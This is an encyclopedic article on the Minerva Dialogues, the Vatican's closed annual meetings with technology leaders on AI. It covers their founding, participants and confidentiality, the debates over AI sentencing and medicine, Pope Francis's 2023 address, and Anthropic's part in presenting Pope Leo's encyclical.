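# The Minerva Dialogues: the Vatican's closed meetings with technology leaders on artificial intelligence

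## How the meetings began, who runs them and who attends

The Minerva Dialogues are annual closed meetings in Rome at which Catholic officials, theologians and philosophers discuss artificial intelligence with executives and engineers from the technology industry. They began around 2016 and are named after Santa Maria sopra Minerva, a church next to the library where the group first met.

The Church has published very little about the meetings. In *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting*, Pope Francis (2023) welcomed scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers from the world of technology, along with Church officials, theologians and ethicists, but he named nobody. Nearly everything else comes from participants' recollections and from journalists who interviewed them.

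The Holy See, commonly called the Vatican, is the central government of the Catholic Church and represents it in diplomacy. A dicastery is one of its departments, similar to a government ministry. The Dicastery for Culture and Education organizes the dialogues. Pope Francis created it in 2022 by merging the Pontifical Council for Culture and the Congregation for Catholic Education. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and one of the most authoritative documents he issues. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, is about humanity in the age of AI.

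### The first session

The most detailed account of the founding is *Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work On Artificial Intelligence*, an Irish Times profile of Paul Tighe from 31 May 2026. Tighe is an Irish bishop at the Vatican who became its main go-between with Silicon Valley. According to the profile, a group of executives approached a French priest, Éric Salobir, at a 2016 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked how to contact the Vatican. One of them was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and early investor in OpenAI. A gathering followed in Rome, in a private library of the Dominicans, Salobir's order of friars.

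Tighe attended and told The Irish Times, "They wanted to alert us to something that was coming." He remembered that "some very senior people" were themselves surprised at how quickly the technology was developing. He was struck by this too, and by the number of fields it would affect.

The site is an awkward one for a meeting between the Church and technologists, because in 1633 a Church tribunal in the same complex forced Galileo to renounce his belief that the Sun was at the centre of the universe. Wachtel (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley Is Turning to the Catholic Church*, an article for The Atlantic, reports that Hoffman remembered portraits of inquisitors along the walls and thinking that it felt "a little bit weird" to walk past them voluntarily. None of the organizers has said publicly that the Galileo connection guided the choice of venue. Salobir is a Dominican and the library is Dominican,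 which is enough to explain the choice.

Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley who has taken part in other discussions between the Vatican and AI companies, told reporters that Tighe had attended "Minerva talks in California" for several years, according to Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026). Every other account places the dialogues in Rome. McGuire was probably confusing them with the separate meetings at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution in California, which The Irish Times treats as a parallel process.

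The year is also slightly uncertain. The Irish Times and The Atlantic both give 2016, as does Paolo Benanti, the friar who advised Francis on AI, cited by AI and Faith. Tighe suggested a slightly earlier start. He told Green (2022) in a mid-December 2021 interview, published in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, that the conversations had been going on for "about six years", which would mean the end of 2015. He also said that he was working in Vatican communications when the early meetings took place, but Francis moved him from the communications council to the Pontifical Council for Culture on 19 December 2015 (Vatican Radio, 2015).

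So either a first conversation took place in 2015, or Tighe still saw himself as working in communications after his transfer. A slow changeover is plausible. He became the culture council's full secretary only in October 2017, according to Catholic-Hierarchy's *Bishop Paul Desmond Tighe*, and a March 2017 headline that Green cites still called him the Vatican's social media guru. "About six years" is also imprecise, and 2016 remains the better-supported date.

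### Who approached whom

The accounts differ more seriously over who made the first contact. The Irish Times says the executives approached Salobir, but cites no source. The Atlantic, which interviewed both Hoffman and Salobir, says Salobir arrived on Hoffman's doorstep in California. It also says the Catholic Church has worked harder than any other faith to initiate contact, and its article opens with the Vatican inviting a group of prominent technologists to Rome.

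In Purpose Nation's *Father Eric Salobir, O.P*, an undated podcast interview recorded after March 2018, Salobir said that both the Church and people "from the tech side" had asked him to bring them together around a table. Tighe told Green that Salobir was a "bridge" who had put people from industry in contact with the Vatican.

These could all be steps in one sequence: a question at a conference, a follow-up visit by Salobir, then a formal invitation to Rome. This is a guess, since nobody has published such a sequence, but it is consistent with all the witnesses' accounts.

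Even if executives did approach Salobir, a priest, in 2016, it seems doubtful that they met by chance, because his work already involved meeting technology leaders. *Deliver Us From A.I.?*, a Fortune article (Heilweil, 2019), reports that the Dominicans created OPTIC, the network he heads, in 2012 to ensure that new technologies respect human dignity, in Catholic teaching the worth each person has simply as a person. OPTIC sought out technology leaders to that end. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, recalled first talking to Salobir in about 2014.

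The Irish Times reports that the executives wanted to involve faith traditions generally, not just Catholicism, and that the Catholic Church had the practical advantage of a headquarters. Hoffman told The Atlantic that he would accept a similar invitation from a council of important Buddhists, but none had come.

### From a friar's network to a Vatican department

Salobir worked in mergers and acquisitions at a bank before joining the Dominicans in 2000. He then edited a Christian radio station and ran web television for a Catholic programme, and later moved from digital media to technology more broadly. The introduction to his Purpose Nation interview lists him as a consultant to the Vatican's communications council. Tighe was the council's secretary from 2007 until the end of 2015, so the two men probably knew each other before the first session. This may be why communications staff were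 among the early participants.

OPTIC began under the Holy See's patronage, but by March 2018, when Salobir spoke to Crux, it was independent and a religiously mixed group of lay people oversaw it. It did research and ran hackathons, including one at the Vatican that month. According to Heilweil, it also held private consultations for technology leaders that could last three days. It is not on record whether OPTIC formally ran the Minerva Dialogues, but it likely did in the early years, since the founder and format are the same.

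By 2023 the organizer was a Vatican department, the Dicastery for Culture and Education, according to the official heading to Francis's address. Religion News Service's *Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future of AI* (2024) names Salobir as founder and Tighe as one of the organizers. No public document explains when or why the dicastery took over. Tighe is the simplest link between the two periods, since he was there at the start and his office now organizes the talks.

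Tighe began his career in Dublin, where he taught and later handled communications for the archdiocese. He moved to the Vatican in 2007 and helped set up the papal Twitter account. After transferring to the culture council, he became its secretary, and he kept that title when the merged dicastery began in June 2022. According to The Irish Times, he attributes his role in the Silicon Valley contacts mostly to being a native English speaker.

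Pope Francis personally backed those contacts some time after they had begun. Tighe told The Irish Times that the pope called him in "about 2018". Business people had visited Francis and urged the Church to reflect on AI more deliberately, and the pope asked Tighe to develop and maintain such contacts. In the earlier interview with Green, Tighe described the visitors as ethically minded business leaders from Europe and said the request led to a centre on digital culture at his council. So a different group from the Californians at the first session seems to have prompted the pope's request, which covered relations with the industry in general. Tighe also told Green that the Vatican's interest and Pope Francis's interest were "two separate questions".

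There was still some overlap. Salobir told Purpose Nation that he had introduced some people from his confidential talks to the pope the previous September for a conversation about AI. The date of the interview suggests September 2017 or 2018.

Tighe is now a titular archbishop, a rank without a diocese to govern. GCatholic's *Recent Appointments*, a register of Church posts, dates his promotion to 21 November 2026 and lists him as secretary of the dicastery's culture section. He was still a bishop in May 2026, when a Crux article called him both a bishop and an archbishop. The dicastery has another secretary, Carlo Maria Polvani, whose appointment the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2025) announced in January 2025.

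### Who has attended

No guest list is public. The table gives the people whom a participant or a news organization has named as taking part.

| Person | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn | His own account in The Atlantic; also Religion News Service |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | Religion News Service, The Irish Times, The Atlantic |
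| Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer of Microsoft | The Irish Times, The Atlantic |
| James Manyika | Former head of the McKinsey Global Institute | Religion News Service |
| Maurice Lévy | Publicis, the French advertising group | Religion News Service |
| Carlo D'Asaro Biondo | Former regional president at Google | Religion News Service |
| Meghan Sullivan | Philosopher at the University of Notre Dame | The Atlantic |
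| Éric Salobir | Dominican priest, founder of the dialogues | Religion News Service, The Atlantic |
| Paul Tighe | Secretary at the organizing dicastery | His own account in The Irish Times |

These names poorly represent the full range of attendees. Most belong to very senior business figures, whom reporters are most likely to ask about, while the scientists, engineers and lawyers whom Francis greeted in 2023 remain anonymous. Few of the people named have described the meetings, and Schmidt and Scott have hardly spoken about them, according to The Atlantic.

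Hoffman has shaped the industry side more than anyone else on record. He has recruited other leading AI executives over the years, and he told The Atlantic that part of his pitch is that the Catholics do not try to convert anyone and often just ask questions. He describes himself as a "mystical atheist", which presumably helps him persuade colleagues who are wary of a religious event. He has not said whom he recruited or how many.

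Brian Green probably took part in the Dialogues, though his participation is not documented. He told Heilweil that he had attended one of OPTIC's private meetings in 2019, where participants discussed AI ethics and whether the technology would centralize or democratize power. That sounds like a Minerva session, but Heilweil's article does not use the name, and OPTIC held other consultations.

Philip Larrey, a priest who teaches a course on technology and AI at Boston College, told Religion News Service that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had visited the Vatican for private meetings with Francis. Those meetings were separate from the Minerva Dialogues, and no published evidence shows that any of the three attended the dialogues.

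Even less is known about who has attended from the Church. Tighe told Green, without giving names, that the first discussions included staff from the Vatican's justice and peace council, Vatican communications and some of the pontifical universities in Rome. No published account names a cardinal as a participant. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago defended the Church's contacts with the industry to The Atlantic, but the article does not say that he has attended. Benanti's remark about the starting date does not show that he attended either.

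### What is not public

Religion News Service reports that the dialogues have no website and follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. Heilweil found that OPTIC's private meetings follow the same rule.

The two articles give different reasons for the arrangement. Religion News Service says it protects people who do not want to tie their companies to "the Catholic brand". Salobir told Heilweil that technology leaders need a place to talk freely about their worries, because the public blames them when something goes wrong and nobody congratulates them when it goes well. The two reasons may apply to different guests.

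The Chatham House rule would allow an organizer to publish an unattributed summary of each session, but none has appeared, and neither have agendas, minutes or accounts. Who pays for the meetings is also unknown. Microsoft, Salesforce and Google supported the 2018 Vatican hackathon that OPTIC, Salobir's network, helped to organize, but that does not show who funds the dialogues.

Exact dates are missing for most of the meetings. The Irish Times reports that the group has met every year since 2016, which would include the pandemic years. The March 2023 session can be dated firmly because the pope received the participants and the Vatican published his address. An April 2024 Religion News Service article mentions an audience "on March 27" without giving a year. Readers could take this for a second papal meeting, but the article's quotations are from the 2023 address.

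The one candidate for a 2025 session is a closed-door meeting at the Vatican that autumn, attended by religious thinkers, academics and technology industry leaders. Newport describes it in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, retelling a story from Meghan Sullivan's newsletter. The description fits the dialogues, although Newport does not name them.

There is no known report of a session in 2026. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the earlier sessions left little public record.

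## What is discussed, and what Pope Francis told the participants in 2023

Participants have publicly described only two discussions from the dialogues in any detail, one about criminal sentencing and one about medicine. The other evidence comes from general remarks by Paul Tighe, the Vatican official who helps organize the meetings, and from Pope Francis's address to the participants on 27 March 2023.

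Tighe told Green that the early sessions were built around shared texts. The Silicon Valley participants chose articles that people with no technical background could follow. By late 2021 the texts had become more sophisticated, but the format was much the same. The academics on the Vatican side found useful ideas in the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and had to explain them to the technologists. Tighe said many of the best conversations took place outside the formal sessions, because people there tried out ideas they would not have put to the whole group.

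Tighe also mentioned in passing that the technology side had extended the first invitation. This supports The Irish Times' account that the executives approached the Church.

### The sentencing debate

Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, told The Atlantic about a discussion of whether AI could eventually be trusted to sentence criminals. He thought AI might make better judges than humans if engineers could fix the technical problems. Someone from the Catholic side interrupted to ask whether people do not "have a right to be judged by humans". The article does not name this person or date the session, and no other participant has described it publicly.

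The article gives only Hoffman's conclusion, but the usual argument for it is based on outcomes. Human judges make mistakes, may give different sentences for the same crime, and may be influenced by prejudice. If an AI system made fewer mistakes, fewer people would spend undeserved years in prison, and insisting on human judges would mean accepting avoidable harm.

Tighe has some sympathy with this. He told Green that he understood why people oppose letting AI decide on parole or bail, since the systems can have built-in biases. But he added that current courts may not be as good as "even a semi-good AI system".

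One difficulty with the argument is that "better" needs a measure. Researchers can count how many people reoffend, but not how many got the punishment they deserved. A system that cut reoffending by giving everyone very long sentences would do well on the first measure but be plainly unjust. Tighe said more generally in the same interview that when people rely on measurement, they leave out whatever they cannot measure.

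The Catholic participant's question goes further, because it would still apply if everyone agreed on the measure and the machine did perfectly on it. Suppose that human judges get 80 sentences out of 100 right and an AI system gets 95 right. The system benefits fifteen more people by giving them the correct sentence. But if every defendant has a right to a human judge, it denies that right to all 100, and would still do so if every sentence were correct. Similarly, a court may not skip the trial of an obviously guilty person, even if the verdict would be the same.

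Hoffman's story does not include the participant's reasons for believing in such a right. One possible reason is that a human judge can listen to the defendant, show mercy and answer personally for the decision. Another is that when a community punishes one of its members, a fellow member should take responsibility.

Supporters of AI sentencing can reply that a defendant who faces ten undeserved years might happily give up the human judge, and that if the right belongs to the defendant, the defendant can presumably waive it. Courts could also let AI recommend a sentence and leave the decision to a person, although this would protect very little if judges approved nearly every recommendation. Greater accuracy does not refute the claim to a human judge, but it does mean that insisting on one would lead to more sentencing errors.

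### "Two different operating systems"

Éric Salobir, the Dominican priest who founded the dialogues, told The Atlantic that clergy and technologists come from "two different operating systems". In the sentencing debate, for example, Hoffman focused on how good the sentences would be, while the Catholic participant focused on what the court owes the defendant.

Consequentialism is the view that only results matter. Tighe told Green that many scientists adopt it by default because "it kind of seems scientific". In a 2024 address on AI quoted in The Atlantic, Francis said that Christian ethics considers not only results but also the values at stake and the duties that follow from them. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago told the magazine that something is lost when people "reduce ethics and morality to a mathematical equation".

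Brian Green, the technology ethicist who interviewed Tighe, similarly contrasted cost-benefit analysis with virtue ethics and human rights in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026). He said that businesses often expect respect for human dignity to cost money and reduce profits. The moderator introduced him as a participant in the Minerva Dialogues, which settles the earlier doubt about whether he had attended.

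This disagreement is different from the one about sentencing. A company that counts only the costs to itself is not doing ethics by outcomes, because a consequentialist has to count the effects on everyone. Hoffman was talking about what would make judging better, not what would be profitable. Salobir's comparison fits the sentencing debate well, but it fits less well where the obstacle is money, since an executive may fully accept the moral argument and still not want to pay.

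### Medicine and other subjects

Tighe told The Irish Times about a session he had attended, where presenters showed how AI could improve diagnosis and produce treatment plans for individual patients. It struck him that unless societies fixed the inequality in their healthcare systems, the technology would be "great for some" and would widen the existing gaps. He did not say when the session took place or whether he raised the point there.

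His worry applies even when the technology works and harms no one. If a well-equipped hospital can use a new diagnostic tool and a poor clinic cannot, the hospital's patients benefit, the clinic's do not, and the gap between them grows. This argument is also about outcomes, specifically who benefits. A technologist could accept it without adopting any Catholic idea of duty, so it may be easier to agree on than the right to a human judge.

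Tighe has mentioned other subjects without connecting them to a particular session. He told Religion News Service that he talks to AI developers about consciousness and "relationality", our capacity for relationships, as things that distinguish humans from machines. He said the developers are not trying to re-create humans but are "creating another type of entity". He told Green he thought that talk of uploading minds to computers treats the body as a mere container for the real person, and that the Church should argue against this.

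### The 2019 public conference

Some of the same people spoke at a separate public conference, "The Common Good in the Digital Age", held at the Vatican from 26 to 28 September 2019. Tighe's office, then the Pontifical Council for Culture, organized it with the Vatican department for human development, and reporters attended. Tighe told Green that the conference was one result of the private Minerva talks, because they had made it possible to bring people such as Hoffman and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla to a public event.

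Lyman's Fortune article, *Here's What Happened When Reid Hoffman and Other Tech Bigwigs...* (2019), covers the opening day. Hoffman told an audience that included bishops that he likes to invest in companies that appeal to at least one of the seven deadly sins. LinkedIn's was greed, he said, since it helps people earn more. The audience laughed a lot, but he went on to describe this as a problem for anyone trying to be moral in a business that profits by indulging human nature. According to a note in Green's interview, Hoffman revised his position in 2021 to emphasize that impulses towards vice also need active limits.

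Tighe said at the conference that our idea of what is moral dates from societies whose members largely shared the same values. He said the challenge now was to find shared values in the largest and most diverse community possible.

Gavin Corn, a cybersecurity director at Facebook who said he was there in a personal capacity, described the company's response after a gunman streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Everyone agreed that the video should come down, but users made around 900 altered versions to get past Facebook's filters. The company blocked 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload, and the video still spread. Corn argued that companies now have to be moral "and very, very fast".

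Green attended the conference and a separate meeting just before it, as he explained in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ethical Issues in AI and the Role of the Vatican* (2019). Together they ran from 23 to 28 September. Green did not call the earlier meeting a Minerva session, but it could well have been that year's, since he has taken part in the dialogues and some of the guests would have been in Rome anyway.

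### Francis's address of 27 March 2023

The only official text about the content of the dialogues is the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), which records the pope's remarks to the group but not the group's own discussions.

Francis told the technologists and Church representatives that their aim was to study the social and cultural impact of digital technologies, particularly AI, and make people more aware of it. He appreciated that the discussion was open to religious values, and called dialogue between believers and nonbelievers a path to peace.

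He then praised technology, describing advances in medicine, engineering and communications as evidence of human creativity and of people's vocation to share in God's creative work. He said AI could contribute to the future of humanity, but only if its developers consistently acted ethically. He was pleased that a consensus had emerged on values such as inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability, and he welcomed the efforts of international organizations to regulate the technology.

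He added almost immediately that reaching a consensus would be "no easy task", because the world has so many political systems, cultures and beliefs. The two statements are compatible if he meant that people readily agree on a word like "equity" but disagree about what it requires.

Francis offered human dignity as his own proposal for common ground. He asked the participants to make the intrinsic dignity of every man and woman "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies". A technology is ethically sound, he said, to the extent that it helps people respect that dignity and increases its expression. This test rules out judging a product only by its average benefit, since dignity belongs to each person. But Francis did not explain how engineers should apply it to a product that helps some people and demeans others.

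He then said, without citing studies, that the evidence to date suggests digital technologies have increased inequality, both in wealth and in political and social influence. He asked whether institutions can hold technology companies accountable, whether growing inequality could weaken solidarity, and whether we could lose "our sense of having a shared destiny". He also criticized what he called a false understanding of meritocracy, to an audience that included business leaders. He argued that if people ignore unequal starting points and treat wealth as earned and poverty as the fault of the poor, the rich are excused from doing anything about inequality.

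Francis then turned to algorithms. His central point, he said, was that data alone cannot measure a person's fundamental value. He urged caution about delegating social and economic decisions to algorithms that process data on people's characteristics and past behaviour. Companies often collect such data secretly, he said, and society's prejudices can contaminate it. Better rules and better data could in principle fix both problems.

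Francis also said that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny him or her the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. This objection is harder to address than his others, because even a system with clean data and very accurate predictions could deny someone that chance if a lender or an employer treated its forecast as final. He asked for caution in using such systems but did not call for a ban, and he spoke most firmly about the loss of mercy.

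He ended with the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who try to build a tower to heaven. In the version he told, the builders wept whenever a brick fell, but nobody said anything when a worker fell. At the end of the story, God divides humanity into many languages, which he saw as a gift because differences force people to learn from one another.

Francis named no company or product and asked for no specific commitment. He also did not discuss unemployment or weapons, although Tighe had listed the future of work as an obvious subject for the Church.

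### How closely the address matches the discussions

Francis's speech most closely matches Tighe's December 2021 interview with Green. Tighe said that inequality is about access to power as well as wealth, and then asked whether there is "even a sense of shared destiny". Francis made the same two points in the same order fifteen months later. Officials often help to draft papal speeches, and Tighe's department organized the meeting, so he or a colleague may have worked on the text, though nobody has said so publicly.

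The influence could also have run the other way. In the same interview, Tighe said he wanted to spend more time on the sixth chapter of *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical, and the address refers to that chapter three times. Francis may have been repeating views he already held on inequality and merit. On those subjects he cited two of his own speeches from 2017, given before he asked Tighe to develop contacts with the industry.

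Francis's warning about past behaviour partly resembles the sentencing debate in Hoffman's story. The Catholic participant in that debate cared about who does the judging, while Francis cared about whether the judgement leaves room for a person to change. A human judge who mechanically followed a defendant's record would satisfy the participant but not Francis. Hoffman's story is undated, so the debate may have taken place after Francis's address.

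Tighe came closer to Francis's point when he asked Green what to do if AI could predict which men were likely to abuse women. Society could take preventive action against them, or it could educate them in advance and help them "recover their freedom". The second option relies on Francis's hope that people can change.

The medical example is a looser match, since Francis mentioned medicine only as a field in which technology has done good. The similarities show that he and the participants shared some concerns, but he could have taken these from many places, because inequality, bias and dignity are common themes in both AI ethics and Catholic teaching.

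### The closed meeting in autumn 2025

The most recent account of these contacts is in the newsletter by Meghan Sullivan that Newport quotes. On the first morning of the closed Vatican meeting in autumn 2025, she went to an optional Mass in an ancient church. One of the technology leaders, whom she would have expected to see in a black T-shirt, sat a few rows away in a brown suit and tie. He told her afterwards that he was not Catholic but had come because his industry was building something that would change life, and he wanted to keep in touch with "what humans have always cared about".

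Newport found the exchange chilling and took it as a sign that AI developers see themselves as priests and prophets. The man may only have been saying that he worried about losing perspective, and one conversation after Mass is not enough to tell which reading is right.

Sullivan does not call the meeting a Minerva session in the passages Newport quotes. Her attendance at the dialogues makes it more likely that it was one. But The Atlantic also mentions a Vatican conference on AI that year, which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attended, so the meeting may not have been part of the series.

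## The case for closed talks with technology companies and the case against

Most public arguments for the Church's private contacts with technology companies come from participants. The objections come from Catholic scholars who distrust the technology and from investors who do not want the Church to slow it down.

### Why talk to the industry at all

Éric Salobir, who helped found the dialogues, told The Atlantic that trying to stop AI is like trying to stop the rain: "You can disagree with the rain, but you will still be wet." On this view, AI will arrive whatever the Church does, and the Church would only lose its chance to influence AI's makers if it refused to meet them.

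Salobir's comparison of AI to rain overlooks the fairly small number of companies that make AI and decide what to release. If AI were like rain, talking to executives would be as pointless as opposing them. Even Hoffman, who supports the dialogues, disagrees with Salobir here. He writes in the newsletter post *Divine Intervention in AI* that building a chatbot that flatters and isolates its users is a design choice, and that a powerful technology goes wherever "the most motivated incentives" drive it.

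Salobir's argument is stronger if he means only that nobody can stop AI altogether. Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest, made that narrower argument to reporters in May 2026. According to Crux, he said the technology is "still malleable", so the Church should try to influence it now.

McGuire, who comes from Ireland, also drew on the conflict in Northern Ireland to argue that people who want peace must talk even to "the perceived enemy". Some people there treated anyone who did so as an enemy, which he thinks was wrong. He said technology companies "are building our future with or without us". Many of their developers worry about what they are making and have asked for partnership, and he thought refusing would be "morally reprehensible".

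But in a peace negotiation each side can usually hurt the other, which gives both a reason to keep their promises. If a company listens and changes nothing, the Church can do little except criticize it in public, and the Church may be reluctant to do that to a partner. McGuire acknowledged that good intentions are not always enough, but said nothing will happen without them.

Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago addressed a different worry, that the Church wants to dictate how engineers build AI. "We don't want to impose; we only propose," he told The Atlantic. The magazine compares this with the work of Pope Leo XIII, who championed the right to unionize and a living wage in the 19th century, when many people thought these ideas radical. The precedent only partly fits, because Leo XIII published his teaching, and the American priest John Ryan helped turn it into policy by writing one of the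 country's first minimum-wage laws, which employers had to obey. Companies can ignore a proposal made in a private meeting.

Hoffman defends the talks as a way to keep technologists from hearing only each other. Without the Church's perspective, he told The Atlantic, they risk becoming "solipsistic and narcissistic". Meghan Sullivan, the Notre Dame philosopher who has attended the dialogues, says she often hears AI developers express the view that "only a few hundred people on Earth actually matter right now", according to *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Meeting people who think otherwise might help, but an executive whose views broaden in Rome still answers to the same investors and faces the same competitors.

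### What privacy is meant to buy

Paul Tighe has compared dialogue between science and faith to diplomacy. He told Green that early meetings should work on points of agreement, so that the two sides build enough trust to "raise the more difficult issues". He was talking about science and faith in general, not about why the Minerva Dialogues are closed, but the same reasoning applies to them, because executives are more likely to admit doubts about a product to people they already trust.

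Tighe also said that journalists instinctively write the headline "the Church condemns." When he and his colleagues worked on a response to the internet, they put the praise first to avoid it. With no reporters in the room, a bishop can criticize a technology without prompting that headline.

Participants in closed talks may never get to the difficult issues, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have. Confidentiality also prevents the public from finding out which companies took advice on ethics and then got into trouble anyway. In Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026), Brian Green recalls that he and others at Santa Clara University developed ethics materials with Google and other companies around 2018, and that this did not always seem to make a difference. He said there were other companies "that we still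 can't talk about", and that some of them "have had trouble with ethics".

Critics who have spoken to the press about the Church's contacts with AI companies have said little about secrecy. Two public statements could support an objection to it, though neither mentions the Minerva Dialogues. Pope Leo wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* that concentrated technological power "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". Ron Ivey, a research fellow at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, was speaking about society at large when he told The New York Times that people need "a public conversation, in our libraries" about why companies are building AI.

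A more common complaint is that companies use religious leaders for publicity, which critics call "ethics washing" or "pope washing". The Atlantic describes photographs with Pope Francis as a rite of passage for technology executives. This complaint does not fit the Minerva Dialogues very well, since a private meeting does little for a company's public image. It fits better if private contacts later lead to public appearances.

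### Objections from within the Church

Michael Hanby, a professor at the Catholic University of America, argues that AI is more than a tool because it shapes its users in ways they do not always choose. He told The Atlantic that "our immersion in this technology is likely to dehumanize us" if we leave reflection and connection to chatbots.

If AI were only a tool, its effects would depend on the intentions of the people who make and use it, and it would make sense to spend years persuading developers to act well. If Hanby is right, well-meaning developers could still do a lot of harm. Talks might persuade them to build better chatbots without addressing the damage he expects from relying on chatbots at all.

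Hoffman would reply that design affects how a product shapes people. He says his firm Inflection built its chatbot, Pi, to encourage users to find more human company. His post offers no evidence that users did so, and Hanby could answer that they were still turning to a machine for conversation. But if some designs are less harmful than others, that is a reason to talk to the designers.

Tighe also accepts much of Hanby's premise. He told Green that technology can itself change people and culture, and that it may carry values from the culture that produced it, some of which may "have to be changed". He sees this as a reason for the Church to engage.

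Popes Francis and Leo have sent mixed signals on whether AI is just a tool. Francis called AI "above all else a tool", and Reilly (2026) reports in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More* that Leo has used the same phrase. After the encyclical appeared, Pakaluk's column *AI?* in a Catholic newspaper described an internet debate over whether Leo had "missed the boat" by treating AI as just another tool. Yet Leo has also warned that AI systems intrude on human relationships by simulating empathy and friendship, which is close to Hanby's concern.

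The Atlantic reports that some Catholics, whom it does not name, refuse to work with the industry at all. The magazine attributes this to differences that may be irreconcilable if technologists see human thought as an inefficiency to overcome. Elon Musk, for example, has described humanity as the "minimal bit of code necessary" for digital superintelligence. Talks could make people who believe this look respectable without bringing agreement any closer.

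Other Catholics regard engagement as a responsibility. The Atlantic cites Saint Augustine, who taught that believers live in both the City of God and the City of Man and cannot cut themselves off from the second. This is a good argument against withdrawing from the world, but the Church could engage without holding private meetings with executives, for example by supporting regulation or helping workers who lose their jobs.

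Cupich, who favours the talks, concedes that they "could go off the rails and even be manipulated" by companies that put profit first. He still thinks the Church should "stay in the game" and try to persuade people. The Atlantic adds that the Church could damage its relationship with the industry if it became too critical of AI. Officials who value their access would then have a reason to soften their criticism, even if no company tried to manipulate them.

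### Objections from within the industry

In November 2025 Pope Leo posted on X that AI developers should "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reposted the message with a picture of a sceptical-looking journalist, then deleted his post after a backlash, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025).

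The meme contained no argument, but Andreessen has argued elsewhere that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Clarence-Smith, *The first American pope*). If AI will help to cure diseases, people it could have saved will die during every year of delay. The argument assumes that moral scrutiny would delay the cures and that hasty development would not itself cause deaths. In his post, Leo asked for discernment, not delay, but in the later encyclical he urged developers to slow down.

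Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, has gone much further. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he called AI critics "legionnaires of the Antichrist", as SpaceDaily's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports. According to Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), Thiel expects the Antichrist to be a kindly administrator who uses fear of catastrophe to win support for worldwide regulation, and he thinks AI safety researchers are unknowingly helping to bring this about.

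Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. They were by invitation only, and the Catholic universities initially linked to them all denied official involvement (Winfield, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep*). In July he said at the Aspen Ideas Festival that Leo was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists (Catholic Outlook, *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*). Later that month he published an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist".

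Bär (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, summarizes the secular argument behind the remark about China: authoritarian states develop AI without restraint, so the West could lose the race if moral authorities such as the Vatican slow the West down. This is a serious objection to one-sided restraint. An agreement that both sides kept would answer it, and Tighe told Green that the Vatican has always strongly supported international organizations. But Thiel also treats worldwide agreements as the Antichrist's method, so there is almost no kind of restraint he could accept. Lichtenberg adds that the theory condemns the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses, and that nobody can discuss regulation in good faith with someone who believes it.

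Andreessen and Thiel were attacking the Church's public statements, not the private talks. Their hostility is still relevant because the executives who accept invitations to Rome are probably the ones most willing to listen.

### The launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*

These arguments intensified in May 2026, when the Vatican invited Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to help present the encyclical.

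The company's Catholic contacts were recent. Religion News Service traces them to an email in October 2025 that introduced Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, to Chris Olah. Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He is an atheist but was "looking for Catholic voices" on ethics. Camosy contacted Green, who visited the company with McGuire in December. Longer meetings followed, including one in the spring with about 15 Christian leaders. No published account describes Olah attending a Minerva session, but Green and McGuire had both worked with Tighe for years.

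It is unclear why the Vatican chose Anthropic. National Catholic Reporter (2026) notes that the company had not signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. McGuire told Crux that the reason was Anthropic's attention to safety, and estimated that it employed 60 of the world's roughly 100 interpretability engineers. Green praised Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but noted that it had not ruled out autonomous weapons forever. The company was suing the Trump administration over that dispute, so the invitation could also look as if the Vatican was taking sides.

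Leo attended in person, the first time a pope had taken part in presenting an encyclical. Olah was the only speaker from an AI company, and the others were cardinals and theologians. In *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), he said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial survival, the research race, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore wanted "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

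This is a strong argument for having outside critics, but it also supports people who are wary of the talks. The Church can play the role Olah described only if it stays independent, and sharing a stage with a company makes it look less independent.

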